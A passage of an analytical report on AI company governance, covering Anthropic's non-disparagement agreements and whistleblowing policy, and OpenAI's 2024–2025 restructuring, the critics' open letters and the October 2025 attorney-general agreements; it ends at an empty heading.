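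Habryka replied that the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear and forbade any mention of the clause. Neel Nanda soon provided evidence for this in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. He had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and accepted a cash payment under a separation agreement. He published the agreement's wording, which said that neither side would make "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party" and that both would keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about his.

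Nanda had also signed the "right to warn" letter four weeks earlier, while working at Google DeepMind. The letter lists him as "formerly Anthropic". Its readers could not have known that he was bound by the kind of agreement it condemned, because he was not free to tell them.

Nanda's terms were milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic offered him new money and did not threaten anything he had already earned. It paid for an independent lawyer, and the clause allowed him to report to regulators and make protected disclosures under British employment law. Even so, he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered walking away. After the forum thread began, he asked to be released, and Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement and the secrecy terms.

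Nanda's agreement was mutual, a type OpenAI had excluded from its own release. However, Anthropic did not announce a general release from non-disparagement, so former employees who wanted to criticise it over something other than safety still had to write in and ask.

### The clause in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, put the safety exception into a public document. Anthropic promises not to bind employees, job applicants or former employees to any non-disparagement term that might deter them from voicing safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers will not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

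Version 2.0 was almost certainly the first to contain this promise. The only earlier version dates from September 2023, when Anthropic still used such clauses by default, and McCandlish cited no existing promise when he defended the company in July 2024. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the July 2026 edition, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains the promise word for word in section 4, item 5.

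This is good evidence for the new-text view. The protection for safety concerns closely resembles what the signatories of the "right to warn" letter had asked for, and the right to disclose the clause answers Habryka's main complaint. Supporters of the enforcement claim could reply that Anthropic was only writing down what McCandlish had promised in July, but he made that promise in response to criticism. They could also cite the mission he invoked, but Anthropic had used the clauses for years without seeing a conflict with that mission.

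If McCandlish's date of 1 June is right, Anthropic began removing the clauses four weeks before Habryka's post, so the post cannot have started the process. Vox had published OpenAI's exit papers only ten days before that date, and the most likely explanation is that Anthropic saw what was happening to OpenAI and checked its own contracts. The forum thread then led to the public admission, the permission to talk about the agreements and Nanda's release. Officials played no visible part, which again counts against the alerting view. Anthropic, like OpenAI, gave up little by making the change.

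Version 2.0 of the RSP also provided for anonymous reports of noncompliance, but Anthropic published the detailed policy only in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go through an outside platform to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister, which may deter complaints involving him. The policy does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic deals with in unpublished documents. By July 2026 the RSP itself required quarterly updates to the board and a choice of recipients for reports, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

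AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is generous, because AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July and SB 53 was weeks from taking effect.

### What the companies accepted and who can enforce it

| What the letter's signatories wanted | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No contract terms against risk-related criticism | Mostly: it reports no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones | Yes for safety concerns, in the RSP since October 2024 |
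| No threat to vested pay | Promised in May 2024 | It says it never made such a threat |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly: an anonymous line into the company, and a stated right to approach agencies | Partly: an anonymous platform for RSP breaches, with reports going to executives |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | Partly: confidentiality clauses can still apply | Partly: the RSP clause does not mention confidentiality duties |
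| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No clear published commitment | No clear published commitment |

OpenAI's position on contracts comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI also told the institute that it fully protected disclosures to outside parties, but the passage it quoted from its policy covers only government agencies. OpenAI's list of people protected from retaliation included current employees and contractors but not former employees, who made up eight of the letter's thirteen signatories.

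The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, well ahead of Meta at 2.2 and xAI at 1.0. On whether non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements exempt safety disclosures, Anthropic got 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and the other five got zero. All three leaders got 10 for protecting disclosures to the media as a last resort, which is hard to accept given what OpenAI had admitted about its confidentiality clauses. Anthropic had not yet published its policy, so outsiders could not check its marks against the text. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published full whistleblowing policies in January 2026.

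Even a good policy may give an employee little legal protection. AIWI points out that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that most US technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that a dismissed OpenAI employee could lose lucrative future payouts.

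Anthropic's clause has a similar weakness. The board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, although Anthropic must publish the new version and record what changed. If Anthropic sued a former employee for voicing a safety concern, the employee could cite the clause in defence, but it would be much harder to sue Anthropic for offering a forbidden contract. It is also uncertain whether California's attorney general could act under SB 53, because Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and handles some of that law's requirements in separate documents.

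Statutes offer firmer protection, but to fewer people. SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks and requires an anonymous reporting channel for them. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 federal financial reform law, bans retaliation only against people who have reported to the SEC. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill meant to close such gaps, had not passed by January 2026.

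## December 2024 to May 2025: the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's corporate structure was harder to change than its exit agreements or whistleblowing policy, because billions of dollars of investment depended on it and two attorneys general had to approve. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. On 5 May 2025, after former employees, academics and California charities had objected, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Unlike the critics of the exit agreements, these critics could cite the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which was legally binding.

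### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its stake in the subsidiary for shares in the PBC, at a value supported by independent financial advisers, and hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would be one of the best-funded charities in history but would no longer govern the company. Not for Private Gain's *November update*, which the plan's critics published after the dispute had ended, describes the planned charity as entirely separate, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

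OpenAI's main argument was that it had to change its structure to raise enough money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would require raising about $10 billion. Five years later major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said that investors at that scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its existing structure capped investors' returns and gave them no share in AGI itself, and Fortune (2024) expected both limits to change. OpenAI also complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit.

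*Not for Private Gain* quotes an April 2025 court filing in which OpenAI said that if it failed to "simplify its capital structure", recent investors could escape some of their funding commitments or take their money back with interest. The largest sum at stake was a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. According to NBC DFW, the round could shrink by up to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December 2025. OpenAI also argued in the filing that it could not offer recruits ordinary shares, while all its significant competitors could.

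Criticism began within a day or so. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags". He wanted to know who would hold the voting rights. He also worried that having a well-funded charity would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", even though product decisions, such as pricing and safety measures, also mattered to the mission.

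### The critics of April 2025

In early April a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups urged the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the restructuring. The coalition's main concern was that the nonprofit should receive fair market value for whatever it gave up, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

On 11 April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit for permission to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. The brief opposed OpenAI's attempt to have the case dismissed, which put the former employees on the same side as Musk, who owned a competing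 AI company.

*Not for Private Gain* was addressed directly to the two attorneys general instead. It was sent in mid-April, delivered to OpenAI's board on the evening of 22 April and published the next day. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed it, told reporters he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

Ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter. Goldman counted nine, leaving out Page Hedley, the first listed signatory, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. At least five of the ten, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had also joined the court brief. Other signatories included Lessig, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the law professor Michael Dorff.

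### The letter's argument

OpenAI's charitable purpose is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and the signatories argued that building AGI was only one way of pursuing it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made the same distinction in a 2019 interview, saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The distinction matters because almost anything that raised money would serve the goal of building AGI, but a change that helped OpenAI build AGI sooner could still work against its charitable purpose.

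Interviews like Brockman's may count as evidence of what the articles of incorporation mean. According to the letter's notes, courts in Delaware and California interpret articles much as they interpret contracts. Delaware courts follow the plain meaning unless the text is ambiguous, while California courts will consider outside evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports. Hilton recalled in a statement to NBC DFW that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly described their duty to humanity as legally binding.

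The signatories also made an argument about the directors' duties, based on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case about a charitable foundation. The court held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. Any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals is beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), even if directors with no personal stake approve it. On this reading, OpenAI's board couldn't approve the plan just because it judged that the benefits outweighed the costs. Nisan Stiennon, a former employee who signed, said the nonprofit's duty to humanity "precludes giving up that control".

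The signatories used Sam Altman's own words to argue that losing control would threaten the purpose. In May 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and described the safeguards that made it work. The letter lists six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt, including the profit caps and the directors' legally enforceable duty to the public. Under the plan, a PBC's directors would control AGI. Only shareholders could sue them over how they balanced profit against public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

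This is also why the signatories thought no price for the nonprofit's control could be high enough. The money would help the nonprofit's purpose only if it could buy a similar degree of influence over AGI, but no such influence was for sale, and OpenAI was not proposing to spend the money that way. The letter compares the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. It also cites a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would not make up for the loss.

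The signatories added that OpenAI might not be paying for control. The PBC shares would replace a valuable economic interest the nonprofit already owned in the subsidiary, and OpenAI had put no separate value on the power to run the company. This should also have worried the California coalition, since a fair price for the shares alone would have left out control, the most important thing the nonprofit was giving up.

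The signatories also responded to OpenAI's case for the plan. They argued that OpenAI staying competitive helps humanity only if the world is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its rivals. They thought the main reason to believe this was OpenAI's legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove. If the worry was that a Chinese company might build AGI first, OpenAI could assist another American developer, as its Charter contemplated.

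According to OpenAI's court filing, investors found the capped profits unfamiliar and wanted a simpler capital structure. That might be a reason to drop the caps, but the signatories noticed that OpenAI had not explained why the nonprofit also had to give up control. The board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. The signatories wanted to keep both the caps and nonprofit control, but they had shown that OpenAI could drop the caps without ending nonprofit control.

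### How strong the argument was

No court ruled on these points before OpenAI changed the plan. The *Oberly* argument makes a stronger case that the board had a duty to protect the mission than that the plan threatened it. Frazier notes that a mission as broad as OpenAI's could presumably cover any number of activities and structures, so a judge might have accepted a board's finding that a richer charity and a better-funded laboratory would serve humanity. But the plan's vagueness weakened OpenAI's position, because the board had published little analysis that a judge could defer to.

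A nonprofit that governs the fifth-best AI developer has less influence over how AGI turns out than one that governs the leader. The signatories accepted that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage and that its competitive position might indirectly help the mission. But they did not say how far OpenAI should be willing to fall behind its competitors to keep the nonprofit in charge. Someone who expects the leading company to shape the future could accept all their legal points and still favour some kind of restructuring.

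OpenAI's record under nonprofit control was also ambiguous evidence for keeping that control. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy and signed the letter, pointed out that OpenAI had backed away from its pledge of computing power for safety research while it was "still notionally subject to nonprofit oversight". He concluded that it would behave worse without that oversight, but one could equally conclude that the oversight was achieving little. The signatories seem to have recognized this problem, because they asked for a stronger board as well as a halt to the plan.

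### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wanted Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to stop the restructuring and ask OpenAI 13 questions. One was why the safeguards Altman had praised to senators in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024. Others were whether the board had approved an investment conditional on the restructuring, which directors had conflicts of interest, and who would own AGI if OpenAI built it.

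The letter proposed that the mission continue to take priority over profit and over winning the race to AGI, and that attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest be able to enforce that priority. OpenAI would keep its profit caps and its Charter's promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI. AGI would belong to the nonprofit or a similar body. The signatories also wanted the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had its own staff and budget. They wanted close scrutiny of every board decision until these reforms were in place.

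OpenAI did not address control in its first reply. A spokesperson told Goldman that "our nonprofit will be strengthened" and that the new company would resemble Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". The spokesperson also said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed it worked there.

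### The announcement of 5 May

Twelve days after the letter came out, OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would keep control. The subsidiary would still become a PBC, but it would have the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would also be a large shareholder in it. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, wrote that the company had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and having constructive dialogue with the offices of both attorneys general.

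In a letter to employees on the same page, Altman gave the same explanation for the decision on control. He spent much more of the letter on OpenAI's need for money, which he put at hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. The company would drop the profit caps and move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked like it might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

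The table sets the announcement beside the safeguards that the letter lists.

| Safeguard | Structure in April 2025 | December 2024 plan | Announcement of 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Unclear: the PBC must consider both |
| Duty to the charitable purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No, for the leaders of the business | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, unclear for the PBC's |
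| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| Nonprofit ownership of AGI | Yes | Not by default | Not mentioned |
| Promise to assist a rival close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Not mentioned |

OpenAI defined even "control" loosely. It did not say whether the nonprofit would own a majority of the shares, although a spokesperson said the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Hedley told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on his concerns, because OpenAI would by default lose its enforceable obligation to put the public interest above profit. He and a smaller group wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. They were right that most of the details were still open, and OpenAI and the two offices spent the next five months negotiating them.

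### Why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control

The attorneys general are the most likely cause of OpenAI's change of plan. OpenAI named them when it announced the change on 5 May, and it needed their approval. The investors' deadline also gave them unusual leverage. Without winning a lawsuit, they could have cost OpenAI up to a quarter of the SoftBank round by keeping the plan under review past 31 December. OpenAI did have a motive to flatter the two offices, because it still needed their consent to the new plan. But it had defended the old plan for months, and it probably would not have given up a central part of it if both offices had been content.

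California's investigation began well before the letter. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (28 October 2025), Bonta stated that his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half", looking first at the initial plan and then at the revised one. Taken literally, that puts the start in about April 2024, a year before the letter and eight months before OpenAI announced the December plan. Bonta may have been rounding, but the letter was only six months old when he made the statement, so it can't have prompted the investigation. Earlier public writing about the nonprofit's duties may have done so.

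The letter could still have influenced the result. Lawyers in the two offices would already have known *Oberly* and *Holt*, so the letter's legal arguments were probably not new to them. Its list of signatories may have mattered more. Both attorneys general are elected, and approving the plan would have meant going against Nobel laureates, prominent law professors and people who had worked at OpenAI. The timing fits, since OpenAI was still defending the plan on 23 April without any promise about control. But a decision that involved the board, Microsoft, new investors and two state governments probably took longer than twelve days, and private talks may have been nearly finished when the letter appeared.

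The announcement is only modest evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI. OpenAI met the letter's central demand, but other critics had also objected to the nonprofit losing control, and the attorneys general could have done so without the letter. The demands more particular to the letter, such as nonprofit ownership of AGI, do not appear in the announcement, and OpenAI openly rejected the one about profit caps.

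OpenAI didn't name the "civic leaders" it referred to, so the phrase doesn't settle the matter. It could cover the signatories, but it fits the California coalition at least as well. The coalition had also asked for a halt, and as a group of local charities and unions it may have had more political weight with Bonta than academics from other states. The phrase could also mean the members of a commission that OpenAI had launched in early April to advise on the nonprofit's future charitable work.

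Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI separate reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, six months after he sued, a consortium led by his company xAI offered to buy the nonprofit, according to Deutsche Welle reporter Kate Hairsine. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* puts the offer at $97 billion. The board refused, but the bid made the December plan harder to defend because anyone could now compare the offer with what the nonprofit would receive under the plan. OpenAI would not have to put a price on the nonprofit's control if the nonprofit kept it.

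Keeping the nonprofit in control also helped OpenAI in court. At the trial in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that "the non-profit still controls the for-profit" and that two attorneys general oversaw its work. She could not have made the first claim if OpenAI had carried out the December plan, and Musk's accusation that its leaders had stolen a charity would have been harder to answer. OpenAI's lawyers could easily have foreseen this in the spring of 2025, but it is only a guess that they did, and OpenAI was never likely to credit Musk in public. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not show how much the nonprofit's control helped.

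At the trial, Taylor explained more about why OpenAI wanted to restructure than about why it changed the plan. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reports his testimony that the restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank and Thrive Capital. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Taylor said the board refused Musk's bid because it did not think it appropriate for one person to control the mission. This suggests that by February 2025 the directors cared who held control. But the December plan would have passed control to a company with many shareholders, so they could have refused Musk and still supported the plan.

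The investors' conditions help explain why OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control but not the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI had told the court that the conditions concerned its capital structure. Ordinary shares without caps would satisfy them, and investors had been funding OpenAI under nonprofit control since 2019. OpenAI could therefore give the attorneys general what they seem to have cared about most without losing the investment. Keeping the caps would have been far more expensive, because the nonprofit would have received most of the proceeds if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI hoped.

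### A partial success for the enforcement claim

The enforcement claim fits this episode better than it fits the exit agreements. Critics cited a purpose that OpenAI had adopted, officials with the power to enforce it stepped in, and OpenAI restored an existing arrangement instead of creating a new one. But the letter quotes no clause in the certificate that requires the nonprofit to control a company. The signatories inferred that requirement from the purpose, using OpenAI's statements about its 2019 structure as support. The result depended on officials who were willing to make the same inference, since a less active attorney general could have accepted OpenAI's broader reading of the purpose.

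OpenAI dropped the caps on investors' profits even though critics had an existing text to cite there too. In 2023 Altman had told senators that "binding legal commitments" limited those profits, a more specific statement than the charitable purpose. Having such a text may have been necessary for the critics to succeed, but it was not enough when investors wanted the opposite and the attorneys general did not insist.

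Although the letter was addressed to two officials, it gives the alerting view less support than one might expect, because California's attorney general was already investigating. If the letter made a difference, it did so by adding arguments or political pressure. The two offices might also have obtained the same concession without it. The public evidence can't rule that out, because the relevant conversations were private.

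## May to October 2025: the conditions OpenAI signed

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI promised that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, but did not define control. It spent the next five months negotiating the details with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the agreements it accepted in October, the mission comes first in decisions about safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. In all other decisions the mission lost its legal priority over profit. The nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns and received ordinary shares instead.

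### What control means under default Delaware law

On 12 May Page Hedley and four co-authors wrote to the attorneys general again, as the group Not For Private Gain (2025). OpenAI had published few details of its new plan, so they assessed it on the assumption that Delaware's default rules would apply. They concluded that the nonprofit could control the PBC and still be unable to make it put the mission first.

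One reason was the directors' duties. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing subsidiary put the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". A PBC's directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and they owe the same duties whoever appoints them. So if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements might have to make the same choice.

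Control through votes is also weaker than the nonprofit's authority to manage the existing subsidiary. A controlling shareholder normally elects the directors and votes on fundamental transactions, such as a merger, but leaves the board to run the business. The group cited a Delaware Supreme Court opinion that describes shareholders' control as often "latent and indirect". Moving to voting control would also weaken the attorneys general, because they supervise the nonprofit's board and can reach the business only as far as that board can.

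The group wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to state that its directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. To make that duty enforceable, they proposed that the nonprofit's board keep at least its existing powers, including the power to dismiss executives and directors, or that OpenAI write an equally strong enforcement system into the certificate. The letter left aside the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, both of which the nonprofit later lost. The group considered these important, but less so than an enforceable duty.

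### OpenAI's reply to California

Three days later OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, answering the California coalition's petition of 9 April. They promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, that it could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. But OpenAI also acknowledged, as Not For Private Gain had argued, that the directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects.

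OpenAI argued that it needed the new structure to compete. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission might control AGI. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them conventional equity.

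The journalist Garrison Lovely, who obtained the letter, contrasted this with a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed (Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*). Both could be true, since some investors may avoid a round that others are eager to join. But OpenAI was not yet failing for lack of money that October, since it was turning some away. Lovely also reported that SoftBank's finance chief had said of the May announcement that "nothing has really changed" from the investor's perspective. SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring, and its view that the two plans did not really differ gives some support to the group's warning that control might mean little.

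Keeping the nonprofit in control also gave OpenAI an argument about how much the nonprofit's assets were worth. The coalition wanted the valuation to take account of Musk's bid, but OpenAI's lawyers replied that the bid was irrelevant because control would not change hands.

### The August letter and the September warning

On 4 August more than 100 people and organisations published an open letter asking OpenAI how the restructuring would affect its legal commitments to the public. According to Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel helped write the earlier letters, the organisers were Not For Private Gain's lead authors, the California coalition and the Midas Project, an AI company watchdog. Nine former OpenAI employees signed. In *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, Al-Sibai quotes the signatories' complaint that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides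 of the table in a closed boardroom".

The signatories asked only for information. Their seven questions covered the priority of the mission, the nonprofit's powers, directors' financial conflicts, the profit caps, the commercial use of AGI, the Charter and the subsidiary's unpublished operating agreement. OpenAI gave them little of this information directly and is not known to have answered the questions one by one. Its later announcements settled some of them, but in November it still had not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders could not work out exactly what the nonprofit had given up.

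The attorneys general could withhold their approval, and they used that power a month later. On 5 September, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware, they wrote to its board about the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) quotes their argument that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. This applied a mission written about AGI to an existing consumer product. The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* reported that the attorneys general wanted safety to improve before they approved the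 restructuring.

Six days after the warning, OpenAI's chair announced that the PBC's charter would "establish that safety decisions must always be guided by this mission" (Taylor, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, 2025). In May the company's lawyers had described only a balance of interests. The timing suggests that the deaths strengthened the officials' position, although the two sides may have settled the clause earlier. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that by 23 September Bonta was "encouraged" by a conversation with Sam Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the dead teenager's parents sued.

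### Terms of the restructuring agreements

OpenAI and California signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions, and the two sets of conditions largely overlap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in all.

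#### Safety and security decisions

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This comes closest to the follow-up letter's request that the mission come first, but that request covered every decision. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other areas where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

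The memorandum does not fully define "safety or security issue", but the term includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. So the committee could arguably bring a disputed matter under the rule by taking it up.

The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit the release. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the SSC an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security.

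The SSC already had the power to halt releases. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published, and states that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before materially changing that authority. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can observe all its meetings. Other members may sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors without full-time staff of their own to supervise thousands of employees.

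#### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but according to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

Such a removal was unlikely at first. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the PBC, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share carries one vote, shareholders opposed to the nonprofit would have needed Microsoft's support and about 84% of the shares held by employees and other investors. Even then, the nonprofit would have chosen the replacements. Removal becomes easier if new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

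The overlap between the boards matters more, because seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, all except Kolter, also joined the PBC's board. If the nonprofit's board voted on dismissing the PBC's directors, its members would mostly be voting on themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Within a year, a second director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but does not remove it.

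The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that can vote on directors. But the nonprofit's board can give up the nonprofit's Class N shares, and its control with them. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court but doesn't let it veto the proposal.

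#### The Charter, reports and other duties

The California memorandum requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which it describes as containing the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is firmer, listing the PBC's use of those principles among the commitments that Attorney General Kathleen Jennings secured.

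Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewal of the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and start assisting it, but acknowledged that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate. The certificate does not include it. An attorney general could easily object if OpenAI removed the Charter from its website, but would find it much harder to force OpenAI to stop competing, partly because the company has not explained how it would decide that a rival was close enough to AGI.

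OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than Delaware's default rule for PBCs. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet published the first one as of September 2026. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter.

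These reporting and notice duties are exceptions to the enforcement claim, since no earlier OpenAI document is known to have contained them. However, they mainly help officials enforce a mission that OpenAI had already adopted. Other terms have less to do with that mission. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties, and the memorandum opens with several paragraphs on jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI also agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", which echoes the September warning but specifies no measures.

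The San Francisco Superior Court will hear disputes over the California memorandum, which only the attorney general and OpenAI signed. The critics have no right under it to demand compliance.

### The three structures compared

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison and the California memorandum. The last column covers the letters of April and May 2025.

| Term | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 | Did the letters ask for it? |
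|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security | Yes, in all decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management of the business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety decisions | Yes, with powers at least as strong as before |
| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers, and the agreed conditions | Yes |
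| Mostly independent board | Yes | No commitment | Yes, but the PBC's board judges who is independent | Yes |
| Promise to assist a rival close to AGI | Yes | No commitment | In the published Charter, but not in the certificate | Yes |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Yes | Not by default | No | Yes |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | Reportedly no caps | No caps | Yes, keep the caps |
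| Nonprofit's equity | Reportedly about 2%, besides profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant | No |

The outcome at least partly matches many of the letters' requests, but that is weak evidence that the letters caused it. The Delaware Department of Justice states that Jennings had pursued three aims since she began her review: the primacy of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control and fair treatment of the nonprofit. Officials like to take credit for outcomes, but she opened the review on 9 October 2024, six months before the April letter, "in reaction to news" that OpenAI planned to convert, so the letters probably did not prompt her involvement.

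Press reporting seems to have prompted it, which supports the alerting view better than anything in the earlier episodes. The letters may have contributed more to the wording. The follow-up letter had asked for the directors' duty to go into the PBC's certificate, and the officials got a narrower version of that duty included there. But Jennings had also hired independent counsel, and a Delaware lawyer would probably have thought of using the certificate anyway.

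### What the nonprofit gave up

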